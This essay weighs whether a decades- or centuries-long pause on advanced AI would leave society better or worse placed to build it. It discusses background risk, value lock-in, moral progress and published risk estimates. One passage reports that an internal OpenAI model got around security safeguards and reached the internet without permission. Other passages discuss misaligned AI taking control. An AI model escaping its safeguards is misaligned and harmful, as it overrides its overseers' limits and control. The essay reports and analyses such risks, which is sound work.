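# Whether the World Would Get Better or Worse During a Long Pause on Advanced AI

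## The question and what it assumes

A long pause on advanced AI would be an enforced halt, lasting decades or longer, to building AI systems more capable than those already in use. Most of the debate about pausing concerns the near term: how much safety research could be done in a few extra years, and whether a rival country would use the time to catch up. But after a pause of fifty or a hundred years, most of the people who started it would be dead, and other governments, laboratories and armies would take up the work. The question is whether they would be better or worse placed than the present generation to build advanced AI and live with the result.

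Some people expect a later society to handle a dangerous technology better than this one probably would, because over the past few centuries people have grown richer, better educated and (with terrible interruptions) freer. Others expect governments, courts and science to lose competence, growth to stall without more capable AI, or a war or an engineered plague to happen first. Still others expect no strong trend.

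Comparing the two societies requires assuming that the pause holds (enforcement is a large problem in its own right), that somebody eventually ends it, and that existing AI stays in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a draft treaty that fits the last assumption. The treaty would ban large new training runs (the computations that produce a model) and research that leads toward superintelligence, but people could keep using the models they already have.

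### AGI, superintelligence and the two kinds of risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Writers draw these lines in different places. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), counts a system as AGI once it could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, in their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, apply the word "superintelligence" to systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so their ban would cover AGI too. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, define superintelligence by its danger rather than its breadth,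 as any AI whose superhuman abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Transition risk is the chance that the arrival of AGI ends in catastrophe, for instance because the systems pursue goals their makers never intended and humans can no longer stop them. Background risk is the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. A society faces the transition risk once, whenever it builds AGI, and the background risk every year that it waits. A background risk of 0.1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a century. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares this position to that of a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the untreated disease carries a small daily risk that adds up, and a more skilful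 surgeon may or may not become available later.

Lock-in is a state in which certain values or institutions become permanent, or nearly so. The usual worry is that a dictator or a small company board will control an obedient superintelligence and have no remaining rivals. Scher and colleagues think that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They also concede that their own treaty could help would-be authoritarians, because it centralizes control of chips and tracks researchers. Lock-in is therefore a danger with or without a halt, though they judge it much greater without one.

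### Better lives, better readiness, fewer dangers

"The world would be better in a hundred years" can mean that life would be better, that society would be better able to build and govern AGI safely, or that people would face fewer other dangers. Arguments from history often use trends in income, health and literacy to draw conclusions about how well society would handle AGI. That inference needs its own argument, because one can improve while the other gets worse.

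Cheaper computing, for example, makes life better in many small ways, but it also makes AGI easier for anyone to build. The number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen about threefold a year, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite, and a decade at that rate would cut it almost 60,000-fold. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a related problem using a mathematical model of two competing AI developers. At the start of a pause, a party that broke the agreement would need 12 months to catch up. After two years in which both complied, it would need fewer than six, because computing power would have kept growing. A two-year pause is still much safer than a race in this model, with about a 7% chance of global catastrophe if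 both developers keep to it, compared with 80% if they race. But the agreement becomes more fragile the longer it lasts, even if everyone is richer and healthier by then.

Safety knowledge also may not accumulate during a pause. In another model, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), researchers who pause too early learn little from the weak systems available to them, and what they learn fades before dangerous systems arrive. That model covers months, and a century might work quite differently, but it is a reason not to assume that readiness simply increases with time.

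Readiness can also improve while life gets worse. Suppose a government tracks every large collection of AI chips, licenses research on algorithms and has inspectors interview the few thousand people able to do that research. The government is much better equipped to stop a reckless AGI project, but its citizens are less free and go without any cures that more capable AI would have found.

Separate dangers build up during the wait. Advances in biology that cure disease can also make it easier to design a pathogen, and Bostrom expects the yearly risk from technologies other than AI to rise. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the transition risk is 20% today and a century of preparation would halve it to 10%. With a background risk of 0.2% a year, humanity would have about an 82% chance of lasting the century and then a 90% chance of surviving AGI, or 74% overall, compared with 80% if it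 went ahead at once. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the overall chance after waiting is 81%, slightly better than going ahead. Nobody knows the background risk to within anything like a tenth of a percentage point, yet a difference of that size changes which option is safer, even when preparation helps by the same amount.

People who agree on every forecast about the next century could still disagree about the pause, because they may differ on whose welfare counts. Those who hold what Bostrom calls a person-affecting view judge a policy by what it does for people who already exist, hardly any of whom would live to see the end of a century-long pause. Someone with an impersonal view counts all the people who might ever live, and could think a safer transition well worth a hundred-year wait.

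### From one month to a few centuries

The best-known request for a pause is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) has since suggested an even shorter pause, in which the United States would stop for one month at an agreed threshold of capability. During that month, countries that had verifiably stopped too would send delegates to draft treaties.

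*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander thinks a good agreement between the two countries "could buy 20-50 years", though they would not have to use all of it. He has in mind a slowdown in which each side monitors the other's data centres and training continues at a slow, agreed rate. He is less hopeful about a complete halt, since technology would eventually let small groups race ahead on their own.

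Other proposals replace the date with a condition. Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last "potentially decades". They say that five years might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough, and that governments can end a long halt early if the problem turns out to be easy. Before lifting it, they would want, among other things, a field of alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of solving problems, and a consensus that its methods work. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites surveys in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe and controllable.

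Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, but they do not seem to want the ban to last for ever. Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and their suggestions for using the time include making humans smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, they call this the most promising of several paths that avoid AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further and argues for closing "the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He leaves open whether anyone should ever build AI beyond the human level. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has spoken of a pause of "just a few centuries". He grants that this may not be likely, and says he chose the figure mainly to remind people that AI could be a change on the scale of the major transitions in evolution, which normally take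 hundreds of thousands of years or more.

Hardly any of these numbers comes from a forecast of what society will be like when the pause ends. They come from guesses about how hard alignment is, or how long two governments can keep a bargain. That is reasonable for six months, and probably for ten years, when many of the same people and institutions will still be around. For fifty years or more, the state of the society that resumes becomes a large part of the case. (Alexander is a partial exception, since he sets some rough odds of disaster and decline against the benefits of waiting.)

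### Where things stand in December 2026

A pause that began now would leave society with the AI it already has. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that by June AI was already writing most of the code at the major AI companies. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated this autumn that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A society that spent the next century with tools like these, and none better, would have no close precedent, which makes it harder to extrapolate from the last two hundred years.

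What a pause would freeze depends on its rules. Scher and colleagues propose limiting new training to 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that. Under that limit, companies could keep running their best systems but, for a while at least, could train only smaller ones.

Without a pause, AGI may be very close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published for the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows things down. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if it could have the best humans in the world. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher bar than AGI as defined above. Only three months earlier,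 the most bullish of them gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. Such a large shift calls for some caution, because the main evidence for the new forecasts is METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Alexander, writing in June, before METR's estimate, gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. On either forecast, a century-long pause starting today would delay AGI that would otherwise probably arrive within the working lives of people now in their thirties.

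The political argument has also moved quickly. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. On 23 September, Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has safety rules in place. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

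OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily begun to slow down a little. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculates that the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, and that the waiting period, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international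 deal, and thinks getting the risk very low will take many years.

Amodei disagrees about stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), at the end of November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He was slightly more open to a pause in a post on 6 December, which AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) covered. He wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that includes China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low", but added "but we should try".

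## The case that a century's delay would help

Even someone who expects researchers to solve alignment within twenty years could want to wait a hundred. The grounds would be historical: people in 1800 would have handled AGI worse than people today, and people in 2126 will probably handle it better still. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Over the past two centuries people have become much richer, healthier and better informed, and most of them have gained rights that their ancestors lacked.
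2. These gains will probably continue over the next century, even without AGI.
3. They will make society readier to build and govern AGI.
4. AGI may make permanent whatever values prevail when it arrives.
5. So AGI would probably go better if it arrived a century later.

Most writers defend only one or two of these steps, and some who do so reject the conclusion.

### Why the gains might continue and make society readier

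The gains since 1800 are hard to dispute. About four in ten children died before age five then, compared with about one in twenty-five now. Average income has grown more than tenfold. Slavery was legal across much of the world in 1800, and hardly any women could vote.

Much of this progress rests on knowledge that a society does not easily lose. *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* cites vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control as changes with immediate and lasting benefits. It argues that many other kinds of transformative change tend to do harm before they do good. A century of new technology might therefore be rough, but people would probably retain their knowledge of sanitation.

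Moral change appears to follow wealth, so it may be less fragile than it seems. In *AI Alignment Open Thread October 2019* (2019), a discussion on a website for alignment researchers, one commenter points out that rich societies are more open to LGBT rights and have explicit policies against racism, slavery and torture, and guesses that human civilisations naturally move this way as they get richer. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives a more statistical version of the argument. Richer nations share a cluster of values, nations adopt more of these values as they grow richer, and those whose wealth rises unusually fast also show an unusually large shift towards them. The usual view is that wealth causes these values, much as it leads to more roads and televisions.

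*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites experiments such as the ultimatum game as evidence that people cooperate more as they get richer. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the split, neither gets anything. The paper also cites research finding that people worldwide mistakenly believe morals are declining, partly because humans evolved to pay more attention to bad news.

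According to *Predicting Future Morality*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks changing circumstances explain the moral shifts of the past few centuries better than progress in moral reasoning does. The sexual revolution, for example, came after the contraceptive pill. The case for delay can still hold if he is right, but it then depends heavily on economic growth, because moral gains that came from wealth may stop if wealth stops growing.

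A century's delay could also make people better prepared for AGI, though greater wealth and tolerance would not by themselves make anyone competent to control it. Researchers could study existing AI for decades without a new generation of systems arriving every few months. People might also become much smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use a pause for this, and genetic engineering might achieve it across whole populations in a century or two. Richer people may also have less reason to gamble on AGI. Someone who is already healthy and comfortable has less to gain from it than someone who is poor and ill, and just as much to lose if it kills everyone.

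A world that had kept a pause going for a hundred years would also have shown that it could enforce a difficult agreement across many changes of government, which is probably the best possible evidence of readiness. But this counts only if the world ends the pause deliberately, and another commenter in the 2019 discussion doubts that it would. This commenter had once thought that, with enough global coordination, humanity could take centuries or even millennia to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Recent cultural change in the United States changed their mind. Their father, who had lived through a Cultural Revolution, used to warn that another might come, and the commenter no longer dismissed the idea that the West was at risk. To them, values seemed to shift through unstable contests over who could display the most virtue, and no country seemed immune.

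The optimist replied that such upheavals pass and the long-run trend resumes. The pessimist answered that a world going through one might abandon the pause and rush to build an AI with that world's values locked in. The optimist conceded that this was quite plausible. It is a serious problem for the trend argument, because a society can improve on average for a hundred years and still resume AGI development in its worst decade. If the yearly chance of such an upheaval somewhere important were only 1%, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%.

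### AGI in ancient Rome, or in 1800

Imagining AGI in an earlier century illustrates the case for waiting. Suppose somebody had built it in ancient Rome and, generously, that it did exactly what its owners wanted. The emperor Augustus would have had soldiers, tax collectors and informers who never rebelled, took bribes or died. He would presumably have used them to keep his family in power and the slaves at work. Slavery eventually ended through some mixture of revolt, war, economic change and political campaigning, and an emperor with loyal machines could have blocked all of these.

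The year 1800 is less remote. Napoleon had just seized power in France, Britain was shipping enslaved people across the Atlantic in huge numbers, and a private firm, the East India Company, ruled large parts of India. Any of them might have used AGI to make its position permanent. And this still assumes that the machines obeyed, which people with no experience of computers would have had little chance of ensuring. (A society able to build AGI would not be much like Rome or Georgian Britain, so the comparison is a loose one.)

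Most Romans saw nothing badly wrong with slavery, so people today may be overlooking wrongs that are just as serious. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest factory farming as a possible example in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. If AGI made today's attitudes permanent, factory farming could become permanent too.

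Whether Roman AGI would have been a disaster depends on whose standards we use, and a Roman who approved of Roman values might have called it a great success. One answer is that he would have changed his mind if he had thought for long enough, and that fixing his values early would be like holding a five-year-old to his choice of career. Yudkowsky once proposed building an AI to pursue what people would want if they knew more and had reflected for longer. If all people would reach roughly the same values through reflection, a Roman AGI of that kind would have ended up with decent ones, and the date of its arrival would have mattered much less.

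Sceptics reply that history is poor evidence of what values people would reach through reflection. When one country conquers another, the grandchildren of the conquered may come to share the conqueror's values, but that is not evidence of what their grandparents would have concluded by thinking. If people from different times and places would reach different values through reflection, the date of AGI matters a great deal, but it is also harder to say in what sense a later date is better.

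The choice of dates also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Rome and 1800 seem like bad times to develop AGI partly because so much has changed since. It is much harder to prefer a century's delay if it moves AGI from 1842 to 1942, when Hitler and Stalin each ruled a great power. And if AGI in 1800 had somehow gone well, it would have spared several generations smallpox and famine.

### How AGI could make values permanent

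Rulers die and their officials have aims of their own, which has always made it hard to keep an institution's goals fixed. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could remove both obstacles, allowing an institution run by AGI to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible, and say little about whether anyone would want to do it.

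Such an institution would need a precise record of its values. Later readers of a written constitution are left to argue about what its drafters meant. With AGI, the founders could store entire minds, whether emulations of particular human brains or newly designed minds, and the institution could ask them about cases nobody had foreseen. Digital error correction would keep the stored minds accurate for billions of years, and keeping copies in many places would protect them from any local disaster.

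The institution would also need staff who stuck to those values. AGI systems could replace every official and soldier, but they would have to keep learning, and new experiences might shift their goals, as happens with people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that before any important decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy with the original values, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. Several copies, each briefed differently, could debate the decision. Many copies could vote, which would cancel out random drift. If the institution was still worried about drift, it could forbid certain kinds of philosophy or halt technological progress altogether.

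Finally, the institution could become too strong for anyone else to disrupt. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. It could then build loyal AGI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, and watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space. With energy sources that did not depend on sunlight, it could survive an asteroid impact. The remaining threats would be hostile aliens and, eventually, the exhaustion of the universe's usable resources.

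All of this assumes somebody has solved alignment. If nobody does and development continues anyway, the three authors expect misaligned AI to take control, and that would probably be permanent too. Either way, the competence and values of the generation that builds AGI could matter far more than those of an ordinary generation, so someone who believes in long-run progress would want a later generation to build it.

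A pause on AGI might not prevent lock-in, because lock-in might arrive before AGI. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that AI well below the human level in some areas, or even the right combination of other technologies, could be enough for extreme stability. Existing AI would stay in use during a pause, and a government could spend the century applying it to surveillance and policing.

### The long reflection

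MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which Hanson quotes at length in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, advises humanity to make as much moral progress as it can before any point of lock-in. MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", a lasting period without the threat of catastrophe in which people have time to debate what a good life is. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Meanwhile, he wants to keep options open through political experiments, cultural diversity and enough free speech for better ideas to spread. He also suggests norms or laws to stop any single country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

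A long pause would not automatically be a long reflection. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens would still threaten calamity, and most people would be getting on with their lives rather than debating what is good. *For A Deep Reflection* also questions whether reflection has to take centuries. It suggests that once AI can do intellectual work cheaply, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than humans could in 1,000 years. On this view, society should build AGI first, then reflect before transforming the universe. That would save a great deal of time, but society would have to face the risks of the transition to AGI with whatever wisdom it already had.

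Hanson doubts that lock-in is as likely as MacAskill thinks. He points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal but their values often change a lot, and that software can last indefinitely yet "consistently rots". He thinks a permanent takeover would require a single AI to race far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Finnveden and colleagues have a partial answer, since no firm has ever been able to consult a fresh copy of its founder before each big decision. But Hanson also doubts that AGI would keep its values in a separate part that stays fixed while the rest learns, and they concede that human minds do not seem to work that way.

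Hanson's other criticism, which is more damaging to the case for a long pause, is that a central power strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might become the permanent ruler. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in, but Hanson complains that MacAskill never considers how dangerous his own regulations could be. Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past, so he sees less to gain from protecting it.

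To enforce a century-long pause, inspectors would need authority over every large data centre on Earth for generations. They could use that authority to seize global power, though this is far from certain, since international inspectors have visited nuclear sites for decades without doing so. But AI research is easier to hide than a uranium plant, so a treaty that restricts it may have to intrude much further into people's lives.

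### Leaving room for moral growth

The builders of AGI could try to design it so that it does not lock anything in. Some alignment researchers hope that AGI would first be used only to stop anyone from destroying the world, and that its builders would then hand the larger questions to some process that lets moral views develop. With the immediate danger gone, humanity could take as long as it liked. Finnveden and colleagues describe how such an arrangement might work. An institution's fixed goal could be that people make future decisions democratically, or its values could change only if certain people decided to change them. Better values could then still develop after AGI, so there would be no need to wait a century for them.

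The plan's weak point is the handover, when somebody would have to give up more power than anyone in history has had. Defenders of the plan reply that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present moral views, and that anyone sensible enough to solve alignment would probably see this. That may be true, but the few people who first control AGI may be those who worked fastest, or those whose government took over the project.

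The plan also requires the builders to solve alignment first, and some of its supporters think the builders will most likely fail and destroy the world. So if the plan works, it removes much of the moral reason for a long delay but leaves the technical reason as strong as before.

### Whether later values would be better ones

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a more basic objection to arguments from moral progress. Whatever process produced modern values also shaped modern people, so it is no surprise that they approve of those values. A man who wandered at random through a city, and judged each street by how near it was to the place where he ended up, would conclude that he had been making progress all along. If values merely wander, the next century will carry them away from today's, and AGI built in 2126 would be shaped by worse values, by today's standards, than AGI built now.

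They offer several explanations of the liberal trend that give no reason to expect it to continue. The trend may have been a one-off that could easily have gone another way. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, for example, modern values might be less individualistic. Globalisation may have rewarded countries for conforming, since shared values make trade easier and war less likely. Or liberal societies may do better economically in a post-industrial world.

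Some of the change counts as progress by standards that people held at the time, which supports part of the case for waiting. Parents in 1800 did not want their children to die, and enslaved people objected to slavery without needing modern philosophy. The economic explanation even gives a reason to delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the liberal trend would continue after AGI, because human labour would no longer have economic value. During a pause, labour would keep more of its value (how much depends on what existing AI can already do), and liberal attitudes would keep some of their economic support. If the trend will end when AGI arrives, any further gains from it have to happen before then.

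MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think that moral progress so far is much evidence that most people with power would eventually work out what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. Many past victims of discrimination and cruelty won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading. Chickens cannot do that, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Engineers might one day design digital minds that never complain about their servitude. The optimist in the 2019 discussion expects people to ban meat from animals once artificial meat is cheap and tasty, but does not think people will inevitably care about the suffering of wild animals. During a century's delay, people might correct the moral errors that become easy to correct but leave many others uncorrected.

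More reflection could also drive people further apart. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but they may not be after 100 miles. On some moral views, the world has already got worse. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of wellbeing, might regret that American families shrank. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four.

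They still think the future could go well, most likely through trade and compromise between people who continue to disagree. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from less than 1% when he wrote his book. If they are right, a society could become readier for AGI over a century without agreeing about ethics. Better ways of making and keeping deals might help more than agreement would, and a long pause would at least give governments time to practice them.

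### A thousand years for one percentage point

Some supporters of a very long pause say that a 1,000-year delay would be worth it if it raised the chance of success by one percentage point. Suppose the chance that AGI goes well is 80% now and would be 81% after 1,000 years, and that the years of waiting have no value. From an impersonal view, the delay is worthwhile if a successful civilisation would otherwise last more than about 81,000 years. If it would last a billion years, one percentage point justifies a wait of roughly 12 million years. Bostrom reached a similar result more than two decades ago, finding that one percentage point could be worth a delay of over ten million years.

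The calculation leaves out the background risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from other causes, and including it changes the answer. That risk would have to stay below about one in 80,000 a year for one extra percentage point to be worth a 1,000-year wait. Some critics of very long delays think it is 1% to 3% a decade. At that rate, a 200-year pause would carry an 18% to 46% chance of catastrophe before anyone built AGI.

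Supporters answer that a world able to stop AGI for centuries, without sliding into tyranny or economic collapse, could probably also prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics. This argument has some merit, since both tasks need lasting cooperation between rival powers. But governments might cooperate on AI because it frightened them more than anything else, and still keep missiles pointed at each other. Critics also say that most people care far more about their own lives than about strangers in the distant future, and would vote against such a long delay.

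If humanity loses so little by waiting, it could use the time for more than AI safety. One proposal is to spend 200 years improving civilisation's wisdom and decision-making. An obvious objection is that nobody knows whether civilisation would become more or less sane in that time. Some people accept this and would instead wait one or two thousand years, because they think social change has been for the better over at least the last few millennia, though not always over centuries.

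The claim that the world improves over millennia generalises from very few millennia, and in nearly all of that time nobody had a weapon that could end civilisation. It also gives little support to a hundred-year pause, because someone who trusts progress only over millennia has no particular reason to expect 2126 to be better than 2026. They would need a pause at least ten times as long, with at least ten times as many years in which something else could go wrong.

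## The case that the world would decline while it waited

Other people expect that after a hundred-year wait, the society building AGI would be poorer and worse governed, if humanity survived that long. Scott Alexander gave a much-quoted version of this view in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his summary of a debate about pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. He added that he expected humanity's future to be "short and grim" if it never got AI.

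### A bioweapon or a slow slide

Alexander thought people would most likely kill themselves with synthetic biology, the engineering of new or altered organisms. If they avoided that, he expected slower problems. Technology and the economy would stagnate, governments would turn totalitarian or give in to mobs, and birth rates would collapse. He also listed dysgenics, the claim that average genetic intelligence falls because educated people have fewer children. He thought institutions were already decaying, and that these problems would together speed up the decay and make the world poorer.

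He did not worry much about any of this, because he thought it would take a few generations to reach crisis level and expected new technology to transform the world well before then. But a ban on AI would take away the technology he was counting on. The only alternative he knew of was genetic enhancement, which he thought would be even easier to ban. So without AI, he saw a better than 50% chance that within 100 years "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%.

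If those numbers are right, and if decline is as bad as destruction, a century-long pause would be worse than going ahead at once, however well people used it. Even if the preparation made AGI perfectly safe, the world would have less than a 50% chance of getting there in good shape, compared with 80% without the pause. But decline is probably not as bad as destruction. Venezuela's output fell by roughly three-quarters in the years after 2013 and millions of people left, yet the country still exists and may recover, whereas humanity could not recover from a bioweapon that killed everyone. Alexander did not say how much of his 50% was extinction and how much was decline like Venezuela's.

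He still favoured some pauses, because he thought short, carefully designed ones could make AI much more likely to go well without adding much to the risk of collapse. If social problems take generations to become serious, the first few years of waiting add little to that risk. He was willing to consider a "surgical" pause, which would come just before AI became dangerous, when alignment researchers had the most advanced systems to study, and would last no longer than the careful developers' lead over their rivals. He was also open to a "regulatory" pause, in which governments would set up an agency to examine new models, much as drug regulators examine medicines.

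Alexander also doubted that a pause could last a century. An online forecasting tool predicted at the time that AI would transform the world in 2040, and when he adjusted it to severely restrict everyone's computing power, he could push the date back only to 2070. This reassured him somewhat, because the worst of the decline would probably not have time to happen.

Holly Elmore, who was leading protests for a pause, wrote to him that he had treated AI development too much as the default. She wanted him to consider that nobody might solve alignment, especially since he expected civilisation to decline without AI. Her challenge is fair, because his comparison works only if AI would probably rescue the world. Someone who thinks AI will probably destroy it could accept his whole forecast of decline and still prefer to wait.

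### Thirty years at 5%, 5% and 5%

By June 2026 Alexander was estimating the risks during a 30-year pause. In *My AI Opinions* he gives a 5% chance that people destroy themselves with bioweapons in that time, 5% that they do so with nuclear weapons, and 5% that society declines into oblivion through a "complexity catastrophe". He calls these "fake numbers" and says that together they are almost as high as his chance of doom from AI, which is still about 20%. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of at least one occurring is about 14%.

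He nevertheless thinks a 30-year pause would probably be good on balance, partly because it might make lesser catastrophes such as dictatorship less likely and might end early. He needs these reasons because, if the destruction of humanity is all that counts, a 14% risk from waiting is worth taking only if the pause cuts the risk from AI from 20% to below 7%. That is a large reduction to expect from a pause that he thinks might help alignment "a little" and would mostly postpone the danger.

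The calculation looks better for a pause once it includes other bad outcomes. Alexander thinks that if AI does not eliminate humanity, there is a 30% chance that its arrival permanently curtails human potential in another way, for instance because a regime with abhorrent values controls it. That leaves a 56% chance of a good outcome without a pause. After a 30-year pause, AGI would need about a 65% chance of going well to beat that. He also thinks that a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would lower the chance of doom by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team in a rush. A nine-point gain from a long pause is therefore plausible, though part of his 30% comes from wars and bioweapons on the way to superintelligence, which a pause might not prevent.

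A five-year pause is much easier to justify. At the same rate, it carries about a 2.5% risk, which would be offset by cutting the AI risk from 20% to just under 18%. Alexander says pauses of this length "seem like no-brainers". He also points out that estimates of doom leave out the value of delay. If AI is going to kill everyone anyway, most people would presumably rather it did so thirty years later.

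His forecast fell from over 50% in 2023 to about 15% in 2026, but he may be no more optimistic than he was, because the two forecasts cover different periods and different outcomes. If the dangers on his 2026 list continued at the same rate for a century, the chance of at least one of them happening would be about 40%. And the 2026 figures cover only the destruction of society, while the 2023 figure also included a slide into poverty and misrule that most people might survive. The 40% is only a rough guide, because he expected the social problems to worsen over generations, which would make the third decade of a pause safer than the ninth.

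In 2023 he rated bioweapons the most likely cause of disaster, and he now rates them one of three equally likely causes. Nuclear war, which he did not mention in his earlier forecast, now accounts for a third of the total.

### One to three points a decade

Critics can oppose very long pauses without predicting decline. Those who put background risk at one to three percentage points a decade claim only that nobody knows whether civilisation would improve or decline. One of them agrees that spending 200 years making civilisation wiser would be worth it if it worked, but the longer that takes, the less likely humanity is to survive to benefit. At 3% a decade, humanity has a 74% chance of surviving the first century.

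The range is wide enough to change the answer. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% today, as Alexander thinks. At 1% a decade, waiting a century makes survival more likely if it brings the AI risk below about 11.5%. At 3% a decade, waiting a century makes survival less likely even if it brings the AI risk to zero. The rate above which no reduction in AI risk could justify the wait is about 2.2% a decade, well inside the critics' range. But someone who thinks the AI risk is 50% today should want to wait a century even at 3% a decade, if waiting would bring the AI risk below about 32%.

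The critics do not derive their range from anything, so it is best to treat it as an educated guess. Alexander's 2026 figures work out to 5% a decade, but a third of that comes from social collapse, which the critics do not list.

Supporters reply that a world able to hold a long pause could probably prevent wars and pandemics too. One supporter lists the dangers that would remain as a very low risk from natural disasters, a slide into authoritarian rule, destructive struggles over ideas, and some share of the dangers nobody has thought of. Much of that list is institutional decay, so the reply addresses wars and pandemics better than it addresses the slow decline Alexander describes. A world that declined far enough might also lose its ability to prevent wars.

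### A collapse, then a race

A treaty could also hold for decades and then fail. In one scenario, governments agree to make superintelligence safe, but the modern world order later collapses for some other reason, and the states that emerge race to build superintelligence. In that case, the world would have done better to go ahead while its institutions still worked. The person who proposed this scenario called it unrealistic and does not expect the present order to fail in the coming decades, but thinks somebody could reasonably believe that it will.

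The scenario requires a collapse large enough to bring down governments but small enough to leave the means of developing advanced AI. Jeffrey Heninger, who studies technologies that societies have chosen not to develop, observes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) that several stages of the chip supply chain depend on one or a few companies. A collapse that brought down every major government would probably also stop the production of advanced chips, leaving the successor states to race with ageing hardware. The danger is greater if governments fall but the data centres and engineers survive, or if AI methods have become so efficient that old hardware is enough.

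The nearest precedent is fairly encouraging. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had nuclear weapons on their territory, and by the end of 1996 all three had given them up. But the United States pressed them to do it and helped pay for it. After a worldwide collapse, there might be nobody to do the same for AI.

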